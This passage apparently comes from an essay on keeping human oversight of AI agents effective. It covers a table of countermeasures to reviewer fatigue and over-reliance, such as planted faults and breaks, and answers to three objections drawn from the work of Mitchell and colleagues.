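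| Have people decide before they see the AI's answer | Experiments with AI advice found less over-reliance |
| Ask people to justify an approval | Reflection prompts increased engagement in a small study of search |
| Reserve approval for consequential actions | Yan's participants did no better with fewer, better-chosen prompts |
| Schedule breaks | Breaks help in laboratory vigilance tasks |
| Present related changes together for review | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
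| Keep the overseer's job separate from that of whoever benefits from approval | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | A new proposal, with no trial yet |

Planted faults, breaks and separate roles have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on whatever is measured. If an employer bases bonuses on how many planted faults its staff miss, they have a strong reason to learn what those faults look like.

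They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a changing plan. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. These points show that adaptation will be harder, but not that it will fail. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more silent defects after they had seen how their earlier work performed. People rarely get such clear feedback outside an experiment, which is a reason to provide it.

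The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. Consistent with this, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster but no better at catching wrong answers.

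The third is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that regulations currently require oversight, and that training on human preferences works badly if the people giving feedback have stopped paying attention. The last point is the strongest because it applies even if alignment methods keep improving. A developer who uses human approval to train a safer agent still needs to know how carefully the reviewers checked its work, and planted faults are one of the few ways to measure this.
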